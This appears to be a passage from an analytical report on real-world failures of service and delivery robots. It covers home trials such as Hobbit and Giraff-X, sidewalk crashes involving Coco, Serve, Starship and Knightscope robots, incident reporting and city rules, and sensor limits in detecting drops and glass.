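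Some complaints concerned visits that went exactly as programmed. Clinicians wanted the robot to ask residents open-ended questions, such as what the person sitting next to them on their last bus ride had been wearing. Residents told the technicians that the robot "had gone insane". The robot also asked people to weigh themselves before breakfast and in their pyjamas, although it could not tell whether they had already eaten or dressed. The team dropped the questions and simplified the weighing request.

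The weighing request resembles TUG's interruptions because it was appropriate on some mornings but not others, and the robot couldn't sense the difference. The bus question would probably have puzzled people in any home, so the term "distribution shift" doesn't fit it.

Most of the other fixes either helped the robot handle difficult situations or, like no-go zones, kept it out of them. For example, software helped it through narrow doors by adding intermediate waypoints. To avoid problems, the robot refused most visits at night, cancelled visits when the internet connection failed, and shut itself down if its battery ran low after dark. Luperto and colleagues report totals for the whole study, so their results don't show how much either kind of fix helped.

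The residents' opinions did not match the failure counts. The robots caused no damage and hit nobody, because the team had made them drive slowly and stop when uncertain, though this also made them get stuck more often. Residents gave their feeling of safety around the moving robot a median of 5 out of 5. They rated ease of voice control at only 2.5, even though the robot got an answer 98% of the time once it was in front of a resident. They also noticed long pauses, which slow internet connections made worse.

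Questionnaire scores can also be misleading. The resident of Milan 2 rated comfort around the moving robot 2 out of 5 but then asked to keep it, so it stayed two more months.

### Hobbit in 18 homes

Hobbit was a robot with a head, a touchscreen and an arm. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes its 2015 trials in the homes of 18 people aged 75 or over in Austria, Sweden and Greece. Each trial lasted three weeks, and the residents could use the robot however they liked.

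Bajones combined visits, residents' phone calls and log data to judge whether each function worked on each day. Excluding set-up days and days when the robot was off leaves 268 days.

| Function | Days it worked fully | Days it worked partly | Days it did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play music and other audio | 235 | 15 | 18 |
| Come when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Drive to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
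| Handle an emergency | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Follow the resident | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Learn a new object | 28 | 211 | 29 |
| Give calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Pick up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |
| Bring an object | 0 | 105 | 164 |

The last row adds up to 269 because of a small inconsistency in the original counts. Bajones's own percentages are higher than the first column suggests because a partly working day counts as half a fully working one. Picking up objects therefore scores 20 to 23%, although it worked fully on only 5% of days.

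Without a laboratory success rate for the same tasks, we can't tell from the counts in the bottom rows whether a distribution shift caused the failures or the arm never worked well. Unfamiliar objects and cluttered floors in the homes make grasping harder, but the calendar, which depends much less on the surroundings, also did badly. Bajones traces many complaints about missing reminders to dependencies between functions that residents couldn't see.

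Vincze and Bajones report in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* that navigation succeeded 98% of the time and that users found this acceptable. In the table, driving to a chosen place worked fully on only 68% of days, but the two figures could both be right. The logs contain about 21 commands a day to come, go somewhere or recharge, and if each had an independent 2% chance of failing, only about 65% of days would pass without a failure. This comparison is rough because residents cancelled many of the commands.

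Hobbit's main purpose was to prevent and detect falls. During the trials it raised 555 emergency calls by itself, and residents triggered another 94. No real emergency occurred, so the trials did not show whether the robot would detect a real fall.

Many of the false alarms occurred during the robot's own fitness program, because the software mistook exercise movements for the gesture that calls for help. When residents reached for the touchscreen, the software often mistook the movement for the "come closer" gesture. In both cases, two of the robot's functions interfered with each other in ordinary homes. The developers later reproduced the touchscreen error in their laboratory.

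*Hobbit* (Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues, 2018) concludes that problems like misread actions appear only in real homes. The touchscreen error suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, that people who use a robot freely are better at finding such problems than a laboratory is, although a laboratory can reproduce them once someone knows about them.

Only one resident ended a trial of the Hobbit robot early. According to Vincze and Bajones, the robot had twice left its charger for no apparent reason, and after the second time the resident no longer felt safe. Hobbit sometimes left its charger by design to start a task of its own, so the log may not have recorded a fault. It also had far more obvious failures, such as dropping or missing objects, but no resident ended a trial because of them.

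### Few homes, and willing hosts

Researchers in both home studies chose apartments that suited the robot. Luperto and colleagues accepted only apartments without pets, rugs or stairs. The Hobbit team ruled out apartments with stairs, high doorsteps, free-roaming pets or carpets that residents couldn't remove. They also took away some mirrors and cables and laid ramps over thresholds. Like the restricted routes in offices and museums, these choices removed many of the conditions most likely to cause a distribution shift.

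Selection of participants continued after the robots had arrived. Luperto and colleagues started with 14 participants and left four out of their results. One never used the robot, and the managers of an assisted-living facility switched off another's during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The other two had poor internet connections. One dropped out, and the other's robot could hardly move for almost the whole study. An ordinary network fault made the robot nearly useless in two of the 14 homes, but the reported success rate of 86% excludes both. The figures also exclude about two weeks of repair time for each of three robots with faulty motor controllers and batteries.

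The participants were also a selected group. They had agreed to live with a prototype, knew whom to call, and often got an explanation within days. A paying customer might have returned the robot after the first midnight alarm.

The number of homes matters more than the number of weeks. If a problem appears in none of ten homes, it could still affect up to 26% of similar homes, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The limit is 15% for 18 homes and 95% for a single hospital, so a problem that Mutlu and Forlizzi didn't see in their hospital could be present in nearly every other one. Running the robots for another year in the same places would hardly change these limits.

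Narrow passages in homes caused trouble for two different robots. Hobbit was 56 cm wide, so the 70 cm doorways it met in Sweden left 7 cm on each side. Giraff-X, which had different sensors, struggled with passages of about the same width in Milan. Two cases are too few to estimate what share of homes have such doors, but they make it unlikely that the problem was limited to one maker or one building.

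## Incident reports from malls and sidewalks

Unlike participants in the home studies, shoppers and pedestrians have not agreed to share space with a robot and have no technician to phone when it does something strange. Most of what outsiders know about failures in malls and on sidewalks comes from bystanders' videos, company statements, lawsuits and city records. These sources often describe an accident vividly but rarely show what the robot's software detected or how many similar trips ended without trouble.

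### A toddler and a fountain

Knightscope, a Californian company, rents out wheeled security robots. Its K5 model stands about five feet tall and weighs about 300 pounds. On July 7, 2016, a K5 on patrol at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto collided with a 16-month-old boy. His parents said it knocked him down, ran over his foot and kept moving. Knightscope said that the robot swerved to avoid him, that he ran backwards into it, and that it then stopped.

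The two versions describe different failures. In the parents' version, the robot either failed to detect a small child or did not react to him. In the company's version, it detected him but couldn't predict where he would run. Either way, a mall robot probably passes toddlers every day, so this was a common situation even if such collisions are rare.

On July 17, 2017, another K5 went down steps into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, D.C. Knightscope first called this an isolated incident and later said the wheels had skidded on loose bricks. Robots often miss drop-offs because there is no surface at the expected distance to return a signal. But if this one skidded, it may have detected the steps and slid towards them anyway. In that case, marking the fountain as a no-go zone would not have helped much, because a robot needs traction to stay out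 of a zone.

### Two broken bus shelters

Two companies run about 100 food delivery robots on Chicago's sidewalks. Coco Robotics started in late 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025. In March 2026, a robot from each company shattered the glass of a bus shelter, less than two and a half days apart.

The Serve crash happened at Grand and Racine avenues in West Town on the morning of Sunday, March 22. Popular Science dates it to Monday, but Sunday has better support. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprinted Chicago Tribune article, gets the day from a business owner whose security camera filmed the crash. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) also gives Sunday. ABC7 dates the Coco crash to Monday, but Coco confirmed that it happened on Tuesday, March 24. Some outlets place that crash in Old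 Town and others in Lincoln Park, and both are defensible because the shelter stood on North Avenue, where the two neighborhoods meet.

The time of day matters because Coco partly blames dim light. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, puts the first crash, Serve's, at about 4 p.m. and the second, Coco's, at about 8:30 a.m. These times are probably reversed, because the business owner says the Serve robot crashed in the morning and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026) puts the Coco crash at about 4 p.m. The article also reports cloudy weather and about 35 degrees Fahrenheit at both crashes, which may be wrong too if its writer looked up the weather for the wrong hours.

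Descriptions of the Serve robot's path also differ. The Tribune reports that security footage shows it rolling directly into a side panel, while Popular Science reports that it was almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veered. If the robot drove straight ahead, it probably never detected the panel, but if it veered, its planner had changed the path, perhaps to avoid something else, and may also have contributed to the collision.

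Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same time. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) reports more specifically that all three sensor systems failed to detect the glass wall. It is more plausible that the sensors were working but shared a blind spot for clean glass than that all three broke down at once, especially as the robot's own video showed that the glass was hard to see.

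Kashani compared the design to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one layer usually covers the holes in another. This works only if the sensors fail under different conditions. If all three miss the same clean glass, the second and third add nothing, just as extra images don't help a camera that faces low sun throughout an approach.

Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, gave a different explanation for the second crash. He said cloudy weather had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and a remote operator had decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts, through the shelter. He said the sensors had not malfunctioned. Coco had recently begun adding a camera-based positioning system, trained partly on images from Pokémon Go players, but told Popular Science that positioning was not the root cause.

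### An edge case or a shared weakness

Coco called its crash rare and isolated, and Kashani called the simultaneous failure of three sensors unusual. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, compared delivery robots to self-driving cars that meet edge cases, which are situations that developers and simulators have not yet modelled. Kumar thinks so many things can go wrong on a street that nobody can predict them all.

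The robots had driven around Chicago for months without a reported crash of this kind. The two crashes had different causes, and a remote operator's decision contributed to one but apparently not to the other. The exact sequence of steps that led to either crash will probably never recur.

Two companies' robots broke the same kind of glass panel in the same week, so the problem goes beyond one maker's bug and may reflect a general limit. The companies may share parts or suppliers, but the simplest common factor is that cameras and laser sensors have trouble detecting clean glass because light passes through it. This kind of hazard was already known, since the CoBots' developers had protected their robots from glass walls more than a decade earlier.

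Kumar's explanation also points to a distribution shift. In winter, dirt and snow collect on the panes and make them easier to detect, and then rain washes them clean. This was also Serve's first spring in the city. Kumar was guessing about these two crashes, but a seasonal cause would help explain why they happened so close together. The two fleets had shared Chicago's sidewalks for about six months, since Serve's arrival. If two crashes fell at random in that period, the chance of their coming within two and a half days of each other would be about 3%. A shared cause such as the weather would make the timing less surprising, but the 3% is only mild evidence for one, because people notice striking coincidences and forget the rest.

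These crashes are better read as a familiar kind of failure in a situation robots rarely encounter. Something, such as a planned route along the middle of the sidewalk, usually keeps robots away from bus shelters. When that protection failed, both fleets seem to have had difficulty detecting the glass. Researchers could test Kumar's explanation by comparing how often robots detect the same shelter before and after rain.

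### How rare is one crash in a million miles?

Hansen said that in more than a million miles of deliveries, no Coco robot had previously collided with a structure like this. A single collision provides little evidence about how often to expect another.

If collisions are independent and occur at a constant rate, Coco's figure is compatible with anything from one such crash in 40 million miles to more than five in every million. The 95% interval is about 0.03 to 5.6 collisions per million miles. At a rate of λ per million miles, the chance of at least one collision in a million miles is 1 − e^(−λ), which is less than 2.5% if λ is below 0.025. The chance of one or none is e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which is less than 2.5% if λ is above 5.57.

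Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, because the number of bus shelters per mile varies from street to street. If Coco's robots passed a glass shelter every 10 miles, a million miles would include 100,000 passes, and the crash rate would be about one in 100,000 passes. If they passed one every 1,000 miles, the rate would be about one in 1,000. A robot that passed ten shelters a day would crash about once in 27 years at the first rate and about once every 100 days at the second. The company's statement is consistent with both rates. If only clean panes in dull light cause trouble, the relevant number of passes is even smaller.

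Coco's million miles also cover several cities, but both crashes happened in one. According to the Tribune, the two companies together logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in Chicago in 2025. If they drove as many again by March 24, 2026, two crashes in 60,000 miles would be 33 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 4 to 120.

If the true rate for both companies were one crash per million miles, the chance of two or more crashes in those 60,000 miles would be about 0.2%. This makes the crashes look more surprising than they are, because Chicago was chosen because of them. But even across ten cities with the same mileage, the chance that at least one would have two or more such crashes is under 2%. Unless the robots drove far more in early 2026 than assumed here, Chicago's sidewalks were probably more dangerous for them than the company-wide figure suggests, perhaps because their routes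 there passed more glass.

How rare the crash looks also depends on what counts as "a structure like this." A company can count all collisions, only those with fixed objects, or only those with glass bus shelters, and each narrower category makes a crash look rarer. A count of all collisions with fixed objects would be more useful.

### Stuck on the tracks

On the evening of Thursday, January 15, 2026, a Brightline passenger train destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks in Miami. Knese (2026), in *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks*, places the collision in Fort Lauderdale on Friday. But FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) quotes Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision and said he came across the robot at about 8 p.m. A letter from Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, to the National Transportation Safety Board also gives Miami and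 January 15. The video reached the news on Friday.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Coco Robotics*, the company attributed the stop to a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot was not making a delivery at the time. By that account, this was an ordinary fault in an unfortunate place. The same breakdown on a sidewalk would have inconvenienced a few pedestrians.

The public explanation doesn't identify which part failed, so the tracks may have helped cause the breakdown as well as making it dangerous. The CoBots' USB connections sometimes failed when the robots crossed an expansion joint at normal speed, and rails could jolt a delivery robot in a similar way. The part might also have failed on any street, in which case the robot broke down on the tracks by chance.

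Either way, a broken part explains only why the robot stopped. Dapelo said that the robot stood there for about 15 minutes and that a delivery worker phoned the company with its position a few minutes before the train came. A remote operator may not be able to move a robot whose hardware has failed, so someone has to fetch it or get the train stopped. The system as a whole failed because nobody did either in time. Patronis asked the safety board whether the collision had triggered any federal reporting requirement and what could prevent similar accidents.

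### Too many robots at once

In another Coco incident, on August 31, 2026, several robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a runner's video of the scene, and CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) places it in Lincoln Park. Coco said that a deployment error had made several robots change their routes simultaneously as they left their station to start the day.

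"Deployment error" could mean that an employee sent the robots out wrongly, a schedule contained a mistake, or the routing software had a bug. All three are ordinary faults, but the error created unusual surroundings because each robot had to get past a crowd of other robots.

Robots in a fleet share software, so one mistake can affect many of them at once. The long deployments in offices and museums could not have revealed this problem, since most of them ran one robot per site. Miles driven are also a poor measure of this risk. A fleet that leaves its station once a day can have only one faulty start a day, whether it then drives ten miles or a thousand.

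### Injuries

The most serious recent report comes from Tallinn, Estonia. At about 6 p.m. on Monday, October 26, 2026, a delivery robot entered a crosswalk against a red light at the intersection of Luise and Tehnika streets. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and the bus hit the robot. Citing the public broadcaster ERR, Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports up to nine injuries. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, says at least nine, but "up to nine" is closer to the original report. The robot carried the brand of the delivery company Bolt, and Starship Technologies developed and operated it.

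According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Pepe Aaviksoo, who runs the company's operations, said "exceptional situations do occur".

These conditions sound ordinary. The signals stand in the same place every day, and Tallinn is dark at six in the evening for months each year. If robots had crossed there safely on earlier dark evenings, something else must have changed, such as the picture on the advertisement. The mistake that the explanation suggests is also particularly dangerous, because if the robot took the vehicles' green light for its own, it would set off just when the traffic was moving.

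According to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a newspaper report, Aaviksoo also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. After two rounds of retelling and translation, this could mean either that the sensor was defective, which would make the failure an ordinary fault, or that an illuminated sign caused a working sensor to give a wrong reading, which would point to a distribution shift.

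The companies also give different accounts of what happened next. The city transport company says the robot left before the police arrived (Kaper, 2026, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*). Starship says its data show that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Both accounts can be true if the police took longer than that to arrive.

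Nobody would have reported the robot's mistake if the street had been empty. A robot that misreads a red light on a quiet evening crosses and drives on, and its monitoring records a normal crossing. The number of crashes shows only how often this silent failure coincides with traffic. An earlier collision between a delivery robot and a bus in Tallinn, in April 2020, injured nobody.

Reports of injuries to pedestrians are harder to check because they rest mostly on one side's word. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a parking attendant who says a Starship robot knocked her down at an Arizona State University garage in the fall of 2023. Wilkins adds that she is 73 and says the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If so, the robot either failed to recognise a person lying in front of it or recognised her and kept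 trying to get past. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him. Both accounts are allegations, and the Arizona one was reported almost three years after the event.

In Chicago, a 33-year-old man told the Tribune he had tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and had needed stitches. Serve said he had walked away without visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. This may not have been a navigation failure, because a robot can follow its planned path exactly and still be in the way of someone who is looking at a bus.

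### Snow

Small delivery robots from at least three companies have had trouble with snow. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports videos of robots stuck in the city's snow and passers-by helping them. Popular Science mentions a viral video of a Coco robot spinning its wheels. Global Estonian's undated *Maailma esimene pakirobotite ummik tuvastati Eestis* describes a traffic jam of Starship robots in snowy Tallinn and a policeman who stopped traffic to help a stuck robot.

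Starship's main engineering office is in Estonia, so its engineers certainly knew about snow. According to the item, more had fallen than anyone expected. As in the Quebec forest, the amount and type of snow may matter more than whether there is any.

In December 2025, Coco said that its robots already had rugged snow tyres, while Serve said that its robots would soon get them. Serve's fleet had arrived in September, so it went through its first Chicago snow without snow tyres. This shift was predictable, and the tyres address at least part of it on any snowy street, but they don't help a sensor detect a curb buried in snow.

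These reports show that the problem recurs, but not how often, because people fix some failures before they lead to an incident report. A passer-by may lift a robot out of a snowbank, for example, much as helpers at the university desk kept resetting their humanoid robots.

### Fixes tied to a place

Companies responded to these failures in different ways. Some responses deal with one known location, and others could help wherever the same problem appears.

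| Company | Problem | Response | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Undetected glass | Slower driving near known bus shelters | At shelters on the map |
| Serve | Undetected glass | Updates to perception software and hardware | Possibly at any glass |
| Coco | Driving through a shelter | A ban on taking robots through shelters, and more training for operators | At shelters that operators recognise |
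| Starship | Misread traffic signal | Routes that avoid the junction during the investigation | At that junction |
| Serve | Snow | Snow tyres | On any street with moderate snow |

Kashani said that a robot can behave differently near a known bus shelter, and that Serve began to implement this immediately after the crash. The idea is reasonable because a slower robot has more time to detect a pane, and halving its speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter. Cities have records of where their shelters are, so the company can cover all of them quickly.

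Slowing down near bus shelters doesn't by itself make glass visible to the robot, and it depends on a current map and an accurate position. A shelter installed last week may be missing from the map, and a robot that has lost its position may not know that a shelter is near. If the underlying problem is glass, the slowdown also misses many other hazards, such as a glass door that swings out over the sidewalk, a café's glass windbreak or the side panel of a shop entrance.

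The updates to Serve's perception software and hardware could help in more places, but the company has released no test results showing how widely they work. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor for the same purpose. Sound doesn't pass through a pane as light does, so the sensor can detect an obstacle in front of the robot without a list of places, even if it can't measure the obstacle's shape in detail.

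To distinguish the effects of the two fixes, engineers could wash panes of glass that are not on an updated Serve robot's map and count how often the robot stops at them. If it stops as reliably as it does at a mapped shelter, the general repair works. A report that no more shelters have broken would not be enough to show this, because the slowdown alone could explain the improvement.

### Who was driving

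In Chicago, a human always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves and people step in when necessary, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026). A shelter crash could therefore be a failure of the software, the person, or the way they share the work.

Coco attributes its crash partly to operator judgment, but the operator saw the shelter only through the robot's sensors, in the same dull light. Hansen's account suggests that the operator recognised the shelter and thought the way through it was clear. A person standing on the sidewalk might have noticed a reflection or remembered that shelters have glass sides. A remote operator who relies on the robot's cameras shares many of its blind spots, and so is a weaker safeguard than an independent observer. Coco seems to recognise this, since its new rule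 forbids driving through a shelter however clear the view looks.

The million-mile figure also includes the work of remote operators, so it describes how the robots and operators performed together. If operators had steered robots away from glass 99 times before the crash, the software would have failed 100 times, but the company would have had only one crash. Researchers counted every intervention on the office robots and could calculate the mean distance between interventions. A company that supervises its robots constantly may not count an operator's small corrections.

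Starship's website claims 99% autonomous movement and more than ten million deliveries, according to 凤凰网. That percentage means people seldom drive the robots, but the remaining 1% could easily include the hardest moments, such as crossing a road, so the robots may still need people then.

Human control can hide the software's correct decisions as well as its mistakes. If the software correctly stops in front of a glass pane and an operator overrides it, an outsider sees the robot break the glass and blames the software. To determine the cause, an investigator needs a time-stamped record of whether the operator or the software commanded each movement, what the software detected and what the operator saw on the screen.

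### What reaches the record

Viral videos overrepresent dramatic failures, such as those involving breaking glass or a train, relative to dull ones, such as a robot waiting ten minutes behind a parked scooter. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* notes that activists in Los Angeles film Serve robots in awkward positions, and that passers-by had first knocked over some of these robots. A clip that begins after the push looks like a navigation failure. People apparently also caused some of the incidents in Chicago's records for 2025. Someone recovered a Coco robot from a canal in July, and in December three Serve robots ended up on their backs or sides, two of them while standing still.

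Video can still provide solid evidence of a single event. Security footage in West Town and a camera on the Tallinn bus recorded the collisions independently of the companies. But these recordings show the outcome from outside and don't directly show what the software detected.

News articles that share one source count as one piece of evidence, though they can look like several. Daily Baltic and Wilkins both drew on ERR's reporting of the Tallinn crash, and The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, based its entry on four press articles and no court or regulator's document.

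Incident databases have the same gaps and also differ in how they count incidents. On July 4, 2026, more than three months after the two shelter crashes, the AI Incident Database's editors created a separate entry for each crash, each based on a single news report. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), from a monitor that collects news stories automatically, treats the two crashes as one incident, so a researcher counting glass collisions would get twice as many from the first source as from the second.

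The AI Incident Database also groups later cases under the first one as "variants" if they have the same causes, harms and AI system. This keeps the list readable but can hide repeated failures, which are the most important evidence here because they distinguish a general limit from a freak event. If Coco robots hit five more shelters for the same reason, the incident count might stay at one. Anyone who uses the database to study recurrence has to count the variants too.

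Unlike someone who posts a viral video, a company has the robot's logs and knows more than anyone else about what happened, but it also chooses what to release. Coco called its crash rare and isolated in the same week that it opened an investigation into the cause. It could know then how many similar crashes it had recorded, but not whether the cause was likely to recur. Its later explanation, which cited the dim light and the operator's decision, is more believable because it was more informative and less flattering to the company.

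Residents and companies in Chicago reported very different numbers of robot incidents. By December 8, 2025, residents had submitted over 350 incident reports to the website of a petition against the robots, while the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city that year. Over 30,000 miles, the residents' count, taken at face value, works out to one incident every 86 miles. If the companies reported five incidents, the rate would be one every 6,000 miles.

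Residents and the companies were counting different things. According to 404 Media, the petition's reports include obstruction and poor accessibility as well as collisions and troubling contact. People who want the robots gone also have a reason to submit reports, so the residents' count is probably too high as a measure of accidents. The companies' count is probably too low as a measure of problems, because a company may leave out a pedestrian who had to step into the road if nothing touched anyone. The number of navigation failures could exceed both counts, since it includes those that operators quietly corrected.

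### What cities require

A city can ask for information that no bystander could collect. The rules differ, and so does their usefulness for estimating failure rates.

| City | What companies must provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2021 rules | Deliveries per robot; duration, distance and route of each delivery; collisions with traffic or property; theft, vandalism and hacking | Remote interventions and near misses |
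| San Francisco, test permits | All test data and any public-safety incidents, when a company asks for an extension | Data from service without a person nearby |
| Chicago, pilot program | Monthly reports | Regular publication of the reports |

The ordinance that began Chicago's pilot, described in City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), left the detailed permit terms to two city departments. These departments review the companies' monthly reports, according to WBEZ. In December 2025, the city added a robot category to its 311 complaints line. The petition's organiser, Josh Robertson, wants the city to release its safety and accessibility data before the pilot continues. The pilot ends after May 2027 unless the council acts.

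Under San Francisco Public Works' permit requirements, a robot test may last 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions. To get an extension, a company must hand over all its test data and describe any public-safety incidents. A human operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot, and tests may take place only in certain industrial districts, away from the streets with the most injuries. These precautions are sensible for a test, but they mean that a clean report comes from easy streets with an operator nearby, and predicts little about how the robot would perform on a busy sidewalk with a remote operator.

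The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) comes closest to measuring exposure. It requires companies to report the route of every delivery and map how often each robot uses each route. Overlaying these routes on a map of bus shelters and counting the passes would convert one crash in a million miles into a crash rate per shelter passed. The same method would work for railway crossings and traffic signals.

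The rules list collisions but not the times a remote operator prevented one. Companies must say where their remote operators are and submit their training materials, so the department evidently regards them as part of the system. Requiring a count of their interventions, with the place and reason for each, would be a small addition. The department also classifies data on individual robots as confidential and withholds them from public-records requests, partly to protect customers' privacy. Publishing the number of passes and interventions for each type of hazard, without routes or names, would protect customers equally well and let outsiders check what a company means when it calls an event rare.

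## Controlled tests of terrain and obstacle perception

In a controlled test, researchers know where each hazard is and can record what the robot's sensors detect. Public reports on the robot in the fountain and the two broken bus shelters don't include that information. Apart from Rhino, a museum guide, the robots in these tests were not service robots but research and field robots that explored caves, raced down a bike trail or climbed stairs. Their failure rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often an office robot would fail, but their sensors work on the same principles as an office robot's and have the same blind spots.

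### Why a drop is harder to detect than a box

Suppose a robot's laser scanner sits 0.5 m above the floor, and a gap 0.3 m wide begins 3 m ahead. Seen from the scanner, the near edge is arctan(0.5/3) = 9.46° below the horizontal and the far edge is arctan(0.5/3.3) = 8.62° below it, so the gap spans about 0.85°. A box 0.3 m tall at the same distance spans about 5.65°, more than six times as much. If the scanner's beams are 2° apart, two or three will hit the box, but there is only a 42% chance that one will enter the gap.

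The relative difference grows with distance. With the sensor at height h, a gap of width w at distance d spans roughly hw/d² radians, while a box of height H spans roughly H/d. At 6 m, the box spans 2.9° and the gap 0.23°. Raising the sensor to 1 m increases the angle spanned by the gap at 3 m to 1.6°.

A beam that enters the gap doesn't reveal much either. The lowest beam that clears the near edge drops only another 5 cm before it hits the far wall, so the robot can't distinguish a shallow rut from a deep shaft from its position.

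A downward slope is hidden in the same way until the robot gets close. In *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation*, Hines, Stepanas and colleagues (2020) explain that the steepest slope a robot can observe depends on the sensor's height and its distance from the edge. A sensor 0.5 m high must be within 0.5 m of the edge to see down a 45° slope. Hines and colleagues note that vehicles moving at any real speed often can't detect a drop until they are too close to stop.

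Many indoor robots carry a scanner that measures only one horizontal slice of the room. *Real-Time Freespace Segmentation on Autonomous Robots for Detection of Obstacles and Drop-Offs* (2019) shows a robot whose scanner detects walls accurately but misses a downward staircase. It proposes using a camera to label the floor that is safe to drive on.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, derives the smallest raised obstacle that a laser scanner will always detect at a given distance. The basic result assumes that the obstacle touches level ground. Ordinary buildings contain exceptions, such as tabletops and ramps, and each requires a different formula.

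### How maps fill in missing ground

Robots that drive on uneven ground often represent it as an elevation map, a grid with one height per cell. Cells hidden behind an edge have no measured height, so the software needs a rule for handling them.

Leaving these cells out can hide the drop. *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) describes software that finds obstacles by looking for tilted surfaces among neighbouring points. At a drop, all the measured points near the edge lie on level ground, so the software finds no tilt. Adding artificial points in the blind area lets the same software detect the jump in height.

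Hines and colleagues built robots for an underground exploration contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Their software divides the surrounding space into 10 cm cubes and marks a cube as free if a laser beam has passed through it. Where a free cube sits directly above an unobserved one, the software places a "virtual surface", which is the highest the ground could be at that point. From a distance, this surface looks like a gentle slope. As the robot approaches, its beams reach further down and the virtual surface gets steeper. If even this best-case slope becomes too steep to drive on, the planner avoids it.

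They compared this method with two simpler ones in a simulation. The robot had to stay out of a trench in one scenario and drive down a ramp in the other, with ten runs of each.

| How the software treats hidden ground | Runs that avoided the trench | Runs that reached the goal down the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Always impassable | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Always passable | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Best-case slope, updated on approach | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

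A cave-exploring robot needs the third method because no one can identify in advance which edges are ramps. A service robot in a mostly flat building is probably better off treating all hidden ground as impassable, since staff can mark the few ramps on its map.

The third method was also riskier in the field than in the simulation. Once the robot reached a spot from which it could recognise a drop, the software took seconds to update the map. At half a metre per second, the robot would travel another metre towards the edge during a two-second delay. In many field tests, the robot ended up on a slope too steep for it and slid towards the drop. The simulation copied the vehicle's shape but not its mechanics, so the ten perfect runs are weak evidence about whether the robot would slide.

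Water causes a different problem because it can absorb the laser light and return no reading. The software could build virtual surfaces only from beams that returned, so a robot on a platform above water might get no warning of the edge.

Elevation maps can also contain obstacles that don't exist. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, used a map that stored the greatest height measured in each cell. Trees and dense bushes therefore became solid walls across the path, and tall grass that the robot could have ridden through narrowed or blocked it. When the robot leaned back at high speed, its scanner pointed upwards and measured less of the ground, so the software had to guess more of the map. An indoor robot with such a map would have the same trouble with tabletops and low signs, unless its software ignored everything above the robot's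 height.

### Ground that looks safe

A laser scanner measures the shape of the ground but not its grip. The friction force on a wheel is at most μN, where N is the load on the wheel and μ is the coefficient of friction. A robot braking from speed v therefore needs a distance of at least v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s, this is 10 cm if μ is 0.5 but 51 cm if μ is 0.1, though the scanner may give the same readings on both surfaces. A robot that detects a step in time to stop on dry stone could slide over it on loose brick. Knightscope gave this explanation for the fountain accident.

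Soft ground such as carpet or snow can instead hold a wheel, because it gives way under the robot's weight and the wheel has to keep climbing out of its own dent. This probably contributed to the STRANDS robots' trouble on carpet, which looks like any other flat floor in laser data. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2021) reports a few cases in which mud or water immobilised field robots, mainly by making their wheels slip.

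Jenelten and colleagues give the most detailed count of failures on difficult ground. Their bicycle robot made 79 runs down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich on four days in April and May. It rode at about 3 m/s, much faster than an indoor service robot. Sixty-seven runs ended in failure, excluding those from one day that the team cut short and two runs that ended in a controlled stop.

| Main cause | Runs |
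|---|---|
| Left the trail | 23 |
| Slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| Hit a narrow obstacle, such as a root or thin trunk | 14 |
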